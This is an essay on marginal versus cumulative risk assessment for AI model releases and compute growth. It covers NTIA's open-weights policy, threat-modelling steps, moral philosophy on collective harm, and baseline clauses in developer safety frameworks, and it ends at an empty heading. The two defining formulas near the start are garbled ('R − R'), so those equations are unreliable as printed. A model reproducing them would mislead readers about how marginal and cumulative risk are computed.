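# Marginal and cumulative assessment of AI compute and capability growth

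## What marginal and cumulative assessments measure

An impact assessment is a study that an authority or company carries out before a decision to find out what a project would change. A marginal assessment measures only the effects a project adds to conditions that would exist anyway, while a cumulative assessment measures those effects together with the effects of other past, present and expected projects. Environmental regulators have used both for decades. More recently, people who study AI risks have applied them to the release of AI models, the computing used to train those models, and data centres.

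Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The data centre would add 100,000 tonnes, or 0.1%. An official making a marginal assessment compares the country's emissions with and without the data centre, and approves it because the difference is tiny. If officials approve similar plans from ninety-nine other companies on the same reasoning, the country's emissions rise by 10%. An official making a cumulative assessment of the first application would have added up all hundred plans and seen the 10% increase before construction began. But refusing that application would still avoid only a 0.1% increase, and the official could not tell from the 10% total which of the hundred companies to refuse.

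The data centre in this example is the increment, the single addition under assessment. In AI the increment may also be a model release, a training run or a modification of an existing model. The emissions that the country would produce anyway are the background. The baseline is the state of the world that the assessor chooses for the comparison. Here baseline and background coincide, but an assessor could instead compare a new AI model with the tools people had in 2023, say, or with a rival's model, and might reach a different answer each time. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with the increment and the baseline. With the background as baseline, it comes to

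marginal risk = R − R

where R is the level of risk in whatever unit the assessor uses, such as expected deaths per year. Overall risk, which some authors call absolute risk, is the whole level, R, with nothing subtracted. A cumulative assessment puts the full series of additions in place of the single one:

cumulative change = R − R

For the hundredth data centre, the marginal figure is 0.1 million tonnes, the cumulative figure is 10 million and the overall figure is 110 million. A marginal assessor treats the ninety-nine existing data centres as part of the background, while a cumulative assessor counts them among the additions.

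### Compute, capability and the people who decide

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer trains a model by running examples through it and adjusting the weights to correct its output. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where one FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Training Meta's Llama 2 family of language models took 3.3 million Nvidia chip-hours, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) price at around $6 million in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. If each chip performed 10^14 operations a second (a round number for illustration), the total would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

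Capability is what a model can do and how well, such as whether it writes working software or answers a chemist's questions correctly. More training compute generally increases capability, but not in fixed proportion. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of computation, so researchers sometimes adjust the raw count and speak of effective compute. Developers can also improve a model after its initial training, by refining it for particular tasks or by letting it use more computing power to work out an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a growing share of recent gains comes from such techniques, so capability can rise without a noticeable new training run.

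Nobody decides how much AI capability the world should get. Companies decide on each training run and release, outsiders modify models whose weights are public, and planning authorities rule on individual data centres. Each decision-maker therefore deals with only an increment of AI growth. Kapoor and colleagues report that various organisations have released hundreds of foundation models (general models that others build on) since OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 itself came out in four sizes over ten months. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer will manage the risks of its own increasingly capable models, and most of the practices in them are voluntary.

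### Where the two methods come from

Cumulative assessment grew out of environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required United States agencies to study the environmental consequences of their major decisions. By the late 1970s regulators had realised that studying each project in isolation misses a good deal. Clearing several thousand house plots can break up a habitat, even if clearing any one of them does little to the region's wildlife. In 1979 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw these reviews, added cumulative effects to its regulations, defining them roughly as the combined impact of past, present and foreseeable actions. The European Union followed in 1985 and Canada in 1995. Practitioners still argue about how large an area and how long a period an assessment should cover.

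The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through a dispute over open weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can monitor users and cut them off. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up that control, because anyone with a copy can share it and train away the safeguards. After the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared in August 2022, users quickly got around its filters and made pornography of real people. Weights from Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and two US senators wrote to the company's chief executive to complain. Critics pointed to the dangerous things people could do with open models, and defenders replied that a search engine made many of them possible too. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a Stanford policy brief of December 2023 that sought to settle such arguments by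 judging open models on the risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology.

### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

Two months later many of the same researchers turned this advice into a procedure. Kapoor and colleagues borrowed its shape from threat modelling, the practice by which computer-security engineers list who might attack a system and how. For each kind of misuse, the analyst works through six steps:

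1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state intelligence service work differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals were sending fraudulent emails long before chatbots.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abuse imagery.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to all this. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds little.
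5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

The team then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, against the list. Only a study of computer-generated child abuse imagery addressed every step. On step four, the central step, four of the seven offered no evidence and two offered some. One of the four, a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, considered whether releasing weights could give untrained people access to pandemic viruses, but it did not compare this with what the same people could find on the internet.

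Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete study may be right, though it cannot show on its own that open models have increased the risk. A missing comparison is also not evidence that the marginal risk is small. The team chose and scored the seven studies itself, and its members included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models.

The procedure gave different results in two worked examples. The team judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the models too, and the closed model ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted the same recently disclosed flaw. It judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop, there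 were documented victims, and good defences were hard to find. The first judgment has held up less well than the second. It assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved, and by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were citing company analyses in which state-associated groups used AI tools in their cyber operations, although those analyses do not isolate the role of open models.

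The framework's designers acknowledge that it cannot weigh a release's benefits against its marginal risk, covers only dangers somebody has already thought of, and cannot make developers and online platforms coordinate. It also has no step for adding up successive increments. In the framework's original form, this omission mattered less than it might seem, because the increment was open models as a class, compared with a world without them.

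### Official uptake

The US government took up the idea within months. President Biden had requested a report on models with widely available weights in an executive order of October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, prepared it. NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, which it defined as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. Commenters as different as Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy & Technology had supported this approach.

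NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it passes three comparisons. It must be greater for models with open weights than for equally powerful closed ones. It must be greater for these powerful models than for smaller models and for technology other than AI, such as search engines. It must also come from future releases, beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public. NTIA's last condition is practical, because no government can recall weights that people have downloaded, but it changes which increase in risk is measured. Kapoor and colleagues had compared all open models with a world that lacked them, whereas NTIA compares the next releases with a world that contains every earlier one, and that world gets riskier as releases accumulate. NTIA recognized part of this problem and added that the test does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally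 unsafe systems exist.

Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a release may arrive only after it. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. NTIA (2024) therefore recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models without mandating restrictions on them.

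Six months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a scientific review by 96 experts with a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for open-weight models. Measurement has lagged behind this agreement. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

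### The case for marginal tests, and the worry about them

The best argument for a marginal test is that it measures what the decision can change. Someone deciding whether to approve one data centre or publish one model controls only the difference between the two outcomes. The background is the same in both, so refusing an applicant because of it would achieve nothing. Fairness is another argument for the test, which NTIA valued because it guards against stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Similarly, European transport regulation requires a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

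Marginal risk is also easier to estimate, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to calculate their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative without it. Suppose that N groups attempt a biological attack each year, where N is unknown, and that access to a model raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%. The model makes success one and a half times as likely whatever N is, and an experiment could in principle show this. Sources of risk that the model does not affect, such as natural epidemics, cancel out when the risk without the model is subtracted from the risk with it. However, the marginal risk is 0.01 × N successful attacks per year, so calculating it still requires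 an estimate of N.

In practice, analysts estimate the baseline from history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using past frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. The method suits fraud and hacking, which have a historical record. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, as the paper notes, so the assessor has to estimate overall risk instead.

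An assessor can apply a marginal test without knowing the total risk, which makes such tests convenient but also worrying. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be small while the sum across the industry becomes substantial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has used the term risk creep for a rise in overall risk made of steps that each pass a marginal test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that if assessors take existing models as the baseline, overall risk from AI could easily grow exponentially. There may also be no moment when the rise becomes obvious. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that develops through many uses and decisions, with no single event to make the process apparent.

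In the data-centre example, the total would at least appear in the national emissions figures, because tonnes of carbon dioxide can be added together and governments count them. AI risk has no agreed unit, and Williams and colleagues think a gradual, unnoticed rise is especially plausible where no regulator or other body monitors the total.

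## When small additions make a large total

The harm done by a series of small additions depends on how harm rises with their total. This was hardly an issue for the data centres, because tonnes of carbon dioxide simply add up. Other harms can rise suddenly. For example, a lake can lose some fish every year and recover, until one year the stock collapses. Suppose ten companies each add one unit of something, and let H(x) be the harm that x units cause together. The marginal harm of the latest unit is H(x) − H(x − 1), and its equal share of the total harm is H(x)/x.

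The table gives four possible curves. Ten units cause a total harm of about 100 on each, so each company's equal share is 10.

| Shape of the curve | Formula | First unit adds | Tenth unit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | H = 10x | 10 | 10 |
| Accelerating | H = x² | 1 | 19 |
| Threshold | H = 0 up to x = 9, and 100 above it | 0 | 100 |
| Saturating | H = 100 × (1 − 0.5^x) | 50 | 0.1 |

On the proportional curve, the marginal figure matches the equal share for every company. On the accelerating curve, the companies add 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, so the marginal figure understates the first company's equal share of 10 tenfold and overstates the last company's almost twofold. Once all ten are operating, closing any one of them would reduce the harm by 19. Adding up that reduction for all ten companies gives 190, nearly twice the total harm of 100.

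On the threshold curve, the first nine assessors each correctly report that their company adds nothing, and the tenth reports 100. If an eleventh company joins, closing any one of the eleven changes nothing, so the marginal figure understates every company's share. On the saturating curve, the first company adds 50, the second 25 and the tenth 0.1, which is a hundredth of its share, because by then the harm is going to happen anyway. The first company's figure also depends on what the assessor expects the others to do. It adds 50 if nobody follows, and 0.1 if the other nine are certain to go ahead.

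If each assessor counts the earlier companies as background, the ten marginal figures add up exactly to the total on all four curves, so subtracting the background leaves out none of the total. Assessors miss the total when they round small figures down to zero, or when they check each one against a threshold and never add up those that pass.

Suppose the assessor refuses any company that would add more than 12 to the total harm. On the accelerating curve, the assessor approves six companies and refuses the seventh, which would add 13, so the total stops at 36. On the threshold curve, the assessor approves nine and refuses the tenth, which prevents all the harm but requires knowing where the threshold is. On the proportional curve, every company passes, however many there are. On the saturating curve, the first company fails, but if three units already exist, the fourth adds only 6.25 and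 passes, as does every later one. A marginal test therefore limits total harm well when harm accelerates, but poorly when harm is proportional or mostly present already. For most AI risks, nobody knows which curve applies.

### Adding up probabilities

The combined probability of a catastrophe levels off as independent risks are added, because it cannot exceed 100%. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%. The tenth developer adds 0.91 percentage points, close to an equal share of 0.96, so at this scale the total is still nearly proportional to the number of developers. With a hundred developers the total is 63%, and the hundredth adds only 0.37 points.

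Tiny risks add up in the same way when people take them often enough. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If a hundred reactors have a thousand components each, and each component has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the engineers run the risk a million times in ten days. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63%.

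The curve flattens much sooner when the individual risks are large. Take three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of aligning its system, that is, of making it reliably pursue the aims its developer intended. Suppose also that the first such system decides the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent later dangerous ones. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that anyone succeeds in building a system, multiplied by 0.9:

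- one developer: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%
- two developers: (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%
- three developers: (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

The third developer adds only 2.88 points to the 89.28% total, although its equal share would be 29.76 points. Because the three are alike, each can truthfully claim that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, but if all three withdrew, the risk would fall by the full 89.28 points. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs, so that removing any one of them changes little or nothing.

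The calculation so far assumes that the risks are independent, but real developers use similar methods, so one may well fail for the same reason as another. If the ten 1% risks are perfectly correlated, either all ten developers cause the catastrophe or none does. The total is then 1%, so the second to tenth developers add nothing. In an intermediate case, the shared method has a 10% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each developer independently has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, and otherwise none does. Each developer's own risk is still 1%, but the total is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), about 6.5%, and the tenth developer adds 0.39 percentage points.

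Correlation has a similar effect on the example with three developers. If they either all build the system or all fail to, the risk is 72% however many there are. Correlated success at alignment makes no difference, since only the first system's alignment counts. It would matter if any misaligned system would kill everyone. The risk from three developers would then be 97.8% if they succeeded or failed at alignment independently, and 89.3% if they all succeeded or all failed.

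Competition between developers can also raise the marginal figure. If the third developer's arrival made all three hurry, and so halved the chance of alignment to 5%, the total would rise from 86.4% to 94.2%. The newcomer would then add 7.8 points, but an assessor who held the rivals' behaviour fixed would report only 2.88 points.

### Objections to marginal tests in AI policy

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a standard for AI policy. They argue that people would not accept the same reasoning about a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. The existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. They are right, but measuring marginal risk would not excuse either laboratory. One laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21.4% chance between them, so the second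 adds 10 percentage points. The excuse works only if an assessor compares the two laboratories with each other, finds no difference and reports that as the marginal risk. The critics add that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor defence when lives are at stake, and that relying on it makes it harder for developers to agree to stop.

Their more practical complaint is that a developer can pass a marginal test by splitting the same increase in risk into smaller releases. If the test allows each release to add at most 2 units of risk and a planned model would add 12, the developer can release twelve versions that add 1 each and reach the same level on the same date. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this for a single company, but increases from several companies multiply. If ten developers each raise the risk by 1% every month, the total risk rises by about 10% a month and more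 than triples within a year (1.01^120 is about 3.3).

The critics also point out that only three to ten companies develop the most advanced models. They argue that one company's marginal risk should therefore be at least a tenth of the total, and that a tenth of an intolerable risk of extinction is still intolerable. The example with three developers was a sound reply to this estimate, because when risks are high, the marginal figure can be far below an equal share. The critics accepted the correction but noted that their estimate works better for small risks, such as the ten risks of 1%. But 2.88 points is small only compared with the total. In a world of eight billion people, a 2.88-point increase in the chance that everyone dies means 230 million expected deaths.

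At such high risks, the developers' problem may also be more about trust than selfishness. A company that faces a 72% chance of killing everyone, itself included, would gain by holding back if it could rely on the others to do the same.

Another reply is that people who work on advanced AI usually justify it by saying that their involvement makes a good outcome more likely, not that it adds little risk. This amounts to claiming a negative marginal risk, which is at least coherent. If the third developer had a 50% chance of aligning its system, and all three were equally likely to finish first, its entry would reduce the total risk from 86.4% to about 76%. A rule based only on the overall level of risk would exclude this developer along with the others. The critics respond that they object to marginal risk as an official standard, whatever any individual's reasons for working on AI. A developer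 can also easily claim to be safer than its rivals, so an assessor would need evidence about both the newcomer and the developers it might overtake.

### Parfit on shares and sets of acts

Moral philosophers have long debated whether someone does wrong by making a tiny contribution to a great harm. Parfit began by rejecting the view that each contributor is responsible for an equal share of the total. In one of his examples, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise them. Five people volunteer, but one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people. If all five stay, the equal-share view credits each with saving twenty lives, so the fifth volunteer should apparently stay. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, and the ten people elsewhere would die needlessly. Parfit concludes that we should judge an act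 by the difference it makes, which is the same principle as marginal assessment.

His next example involves a threshold. If four volunteers are needed to save a hundred miners and only four are available, all hundred lives depend on each volunteer. A volunteer should therefore join even if he could save fifty people elsewhere, although his equal share of the miners is only twenty-five.

Parfit also considered it a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether the man dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without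 the word "smallest", the group could include people who had nothing to do with the harm.

This principle does not require people to add to a total regardless of the effect. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Someone who arrives later and finds the cart full has no reason to add a pint that would only overflow. Each of the first thousand gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice, and Parfit thinks each should still do it. He takes the same view of harm. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount, and the victims end up in agony. Parfit argues that each torturer acts wrongly, even if nobody can feel what any one of them did. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore such effects when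 they fall on large numbers of people, but found Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable.

Parfit's two principles give 2.88 points for the difference that any one of the three AI developers makes and 89.28 points for what they do together.

### When the expected marginal harm equals the average

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) defended consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. Kagan tried to show that the difference made by single acts is enough to explain why they are wrong. He argued that in every case of this kind, some acts do make a difference. If a victim reports no pain when no switches are on and agony when a thousand are on, the report must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference to how the victim feels. Since nobody knows in advance which act it will be, we should calculate the expected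 harm.

His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases have no effect on the number of birds that farmers raise. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken. More generally, if n people together cause a harm B by crossing a single threshold, each has a 1/n chance of being decisive and causes an expected harm of B/n, which is the average harm per person.

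Kagan then corrects a simplification in this account. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and would still order two if any one of them had bought nothing. Even the fiftieth customer made no difference, since somebody else would have become the fiftieth. A purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and in that case every customer's purchase matters. The chance is still 1 in 25, so the expected effect is the same.

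As Kagan acknowledges, the equality depends on the shopper not knowing how close sales are to triggering the next order. A shopper who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today knows that a 67th purchase will have no effect. If a light at the counter flashed yellow after the 24th sale, the next customer would know that buying one chicken would trigger an order for 25 more. The marginal effect is zero in the first case and 25 times the average in the second.

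Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know enough for the equality to fail. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the following month. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, for an expected effect of one shirt. But sales have stayed near 15,000 for years, and a customer who knows this should think the chance of landing exactly on the threshold is almost zero. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect is about 0.00000006 of a shirt, which would still be far below one if it were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

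Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar buffers. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and a household that turns off its lights changes the local voltage by less than a power company can measure. Even small buffers can absorb such changes if they are reliable. His criticism refutes the claim that expected marginal harm always equals the average, but it does not show that expected marginal harm is always tiny. That depends on how far the total is from the next threshold, and evidence that the total is close would raise expected marginal harm above the average.

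The equality therefore holds when the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between one threshold and the next, and when the harm at each threshold is proportional to the number of acts between thresholds. It fails if an assessor knows roughly where the total stands, or if crossing later thresholds does more damage than crossing earlier ones. In the second case, the average mixes mild early steps with severe later ones, as on the accelerating curve in the table. Richard's buffer was reliable because his sales hardly changed from month to month. AI capability and training compute are growing, so an increment that falls well short of a limit this year gives little assurance that a similar one will next year.

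### Thresholds that others would cross anyway

Growth creates a different difficulty, which Julia Nefsky discusses in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Suppose a car journey pushes greenhouse gases over a damaging threshold. Billions of other people are also producing emissions, so the threshold would have been crossed a fraction of a second later anyway, and the journey changed only the timing. John Broome has replied that weather is chaotic and that even a tiny change in timing might cause a storm. Nefsky answers that it might equally well prevent one, so the two chances cancel out.

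She accepts one exception. If global emissions peak and then fall, the peak might come exactly at a threshold, and each journey would then have made a real difference. She considers this very unlikely, but Kagan's argument works even if the chance is small. If the peak is equally likely to fall anywhere between two thresholds, the chance that one journey is decisive is proportional to its emissions, and the expected harm is again the average. The key question is whether an increment raises the final total or only makes the total reach a given level sooner. The same question applies to AI. A model release that others would have matched within a month brings the risk forward by at most a month, whereas one that permanently raises what is available to an attacker adds to the total.

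Nefsky has a further objection that applies even if the expected harm is large enough to count. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun every Sunday, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If the two trips produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure, the calculation implies that either both are wrong or neither is, but most people would blame only Ms. Lavish. A marginal test has the same limitation in AI policy, because it treats one developer's fiftieth release like another developer's first if both add the same amount of risk. Any rule that distinguishes them needs a way to divide the total among developers.

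Philosophers also disagree about whether thresholds always exist. In her 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky argued that an overfished population might have no precise number of fish at which it stops recovering. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that such harms come in degrees. Either many of the acts each do a little damage or a few do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but thinks that Nefsky has not shown Kagan's conclusion to be false. Nefsky's own solution, in her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help bring something about without making a difference. On that view, a developer could bear some responsibility for a catastrophe that would have happened without it, even though the marginal figure for its model was zero.

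The case for a marginal test is strongest when even joint restraint would fail. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's restraint pointless often apply equally to the group. If a buffer is too large for everyone who might plausibly hold back to use up, their joint restraint would achieve nothing either. For the ten companies on the threshold curve, the argument depends on how many could be persuaded to stop. If twenty companies are operating and only three would ever stop, seventeen units remain and the harm is still 100, so each company's assessment of zero is also correct for the three together. If eleven would stop, nine units remain and all the harm disappears, although each company's own assessment is still zero.

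## Choosing the baseline: a fixed year, the last model or a competitor

The marginal figure for a new AI model depends on the baseline, and developers have at least six to choose from.

Suppose a group attempting a biological attack would have a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2023. A developer's previous model raised this to 3%, and a rival's model, the strongest now available, raises it to 4%. The developer wants to release a model that would raise the chance to 4.4%, and expects the rival to release one in three months that would raise the chance to 4.6%.

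| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 2% | 2.4 points |
| Developer's previous model | 3% | 1.4 points |
| Strongest model available | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Rival's expected model | 4.6% | nothing |

If attackers use whichever model helps them most, the release adds 0.4 points on the day it happens. The 2.4 points include what the rival's model has already contributed, which the developer cannot undo by withholding its own model. The 1.4 points are mainly useful to engineers who want to know what changed between two versions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a comparison of this kind in 2024, when it assessed an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

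The zero in the last row is the least reliable figure. The rival's model may arrive late, or with better safeguards than the developer assumed. Even if the forecast is right, the release adds 0.4 points for three months. Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each release early because they expect the other to, both will have released earlier than they wanted.

Developers can also compare a model with people by giving both the same tasks. Human experts improve slowly, so this baseline hardly changes between releases. But it measures capability, and an assessor who learns that a model matches a virologist must still estimate how many attackers lack a virologist's help. The sixth baseline is a particular competitor's model. Developers usually look at that model and its safeguards to decide how heavily to protect their own.

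### Ten releases that all pass

Suppose a release is acceptable if its risk is no more than 15% above that of the riskiest model already available. If that risk starts at 100 and each of ten successive releases is 10% riskier than the one before, all ten pass, and the risk reaches 100 × 1.1^10, or about 259. If each release had been 15% riskier, the risk would have reached about 405.

With a fixed baseline and the same 15% allowance, the first release, at 110, passes, but the second, at 121, fails, as does every later one.

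A percentage allowance also grows with the level of risk. The first release in the series adds 10 units and the tenth adds almost 24. A cap of 15 units per release would stop the sixth, which would add 16. The developer could then trim that release to 15 units and keep adding 15 each time, so the cap would slow the rise but not end it.

The developer's own previous model can be a stricter baseline than the market. A single developer who makes all ten releases would pass the test every time. If two developers take turns instead, each one's new model is 21% riskier than its own last one, and both fail from their second releases onwards. A developer whose last model was far behind the market would also fail, even if its new model gave attackers nothing they didn't already have.

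Real frameworks are harder to check than this example because developers rarely state a percentage. They use words such as "meaningful" and "small", so two assessors could disagree about whether a 10% step counts. The example also assumes that defences do not change. If hospitals, software companies or governments adapt between releases, the risk from a model at 259 could be lower than a comparison with the fixed baseline implies, and an assessor who ignored this would overstate the drift.

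Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers do not consistently specify in their policies which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. When a developer reports that a model adds little risk, readers may therefore not know whether the comparison is with a search engine or with last month's strongest model.

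Alaga and Chen warn that as developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They ask developers to state their baseline, to be more open about the factors that affect risk, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it reaches an unacceptable level. Stating the baseline would take a developer almost no effort, but reducing the combined risk is harder because no single developer controls it.

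The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, had described the same trade-off in June 2025. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* compares two approaches to deciding whether a model is safe enough to train further or deploy. The first is to set a standard at one date and never change it. This is consistent and easy to check, but it may hold the developer back while less careful rivals proceed. It also doesn't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for instance, an attack becomes easier whether or not the attacker uses a chatbot.

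An assessor can partly answer this last objection by fixing only the AI models in the comparison and letting everything else change. The assessor then asks how much more an attacker can do with today's AI than with the models of 2023, given today's laboratories and defences. This comparison becomes more hypothetical every year because fewer people work without newer models, but it separates the effect of AI from other trends.

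The Forum's alternative is to assess what a model adds to what is already possible. This lets developers respond to changing conditions, but the Forum acknowledges that small increases may compound into risk creep. It adds that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. In the example, one reckless release at 200 would let every other developer go to 230 immediately. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it was admitting weaknesses in a method its own members use.

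The Forum left the choice open. It suggested that developers might promise safety standards as strict as those then prevailing in the industry, and share enough information for others to compare. That would stop one developer from falling below its peers, but if the prevailing standard can change, they could all lower their standards together.

Marginal risk also affects which dangers a framework covers. The Forum considers frameworks most useful for risks that a model heightens, rather than those where it only works about as well as existing tools. If "existing tools" includes other AI models, a framework could drop a danger because several companies had already created it.

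### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The quotations below from companies other than Anthropic date from 2025, and all of these companies revise their frameworks.

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, contained no such provision. In April 2025 the company added a section headed "marginal risk". It deals with a rival who releases a system with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's names for its two capability thresholds, but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it might then reduce the safeguards it requires of itself, under these conditions:

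- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than a comparison with the rival alone, because they also refer to overall risk. But the last one still allows a company to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If other companies with the same clause did likewise, the industry's safeguards would end up only slightly better than those of its least careful member.

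Meta's framework of February 2025 builds the comparison into its definition of danger by setting thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. As with Parfit's two gunmen, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither is uniquely enabling, although the attack depends on at least one of them existing. The first to appear might have met the definition on its release date, but the second never would. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

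They also noticed that Meta may accept weaker safeguards for a useful model, because it considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below the critical threshold. Other companies that use Meta's models as a baseline could then weaken their own safeguards without weighing any such benefit.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. Both 2025 versions let it adjust the recommended level of security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of models already available. The February version compared the model with widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version dropped that condition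 and compared it with publicly available models that had weaker security.

The reasoning behind this clause is strongest for the theft of weights, because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model no better than one anybody can download. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to accept this argument for security when the baseline is an open model. Williams and colleagues could not tell whether the code also allows developers to use competitors as a baseline for safety, for example when deciding which requests a model should refuse.

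Microsoft and Amazon define their baselines more loosely. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". An Amazon assessor could read "existing tools" as search engines alone or as every chatbot on the market. Alaga and Chen want developers to remove this kind of ambiguity.

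### What a company must verify

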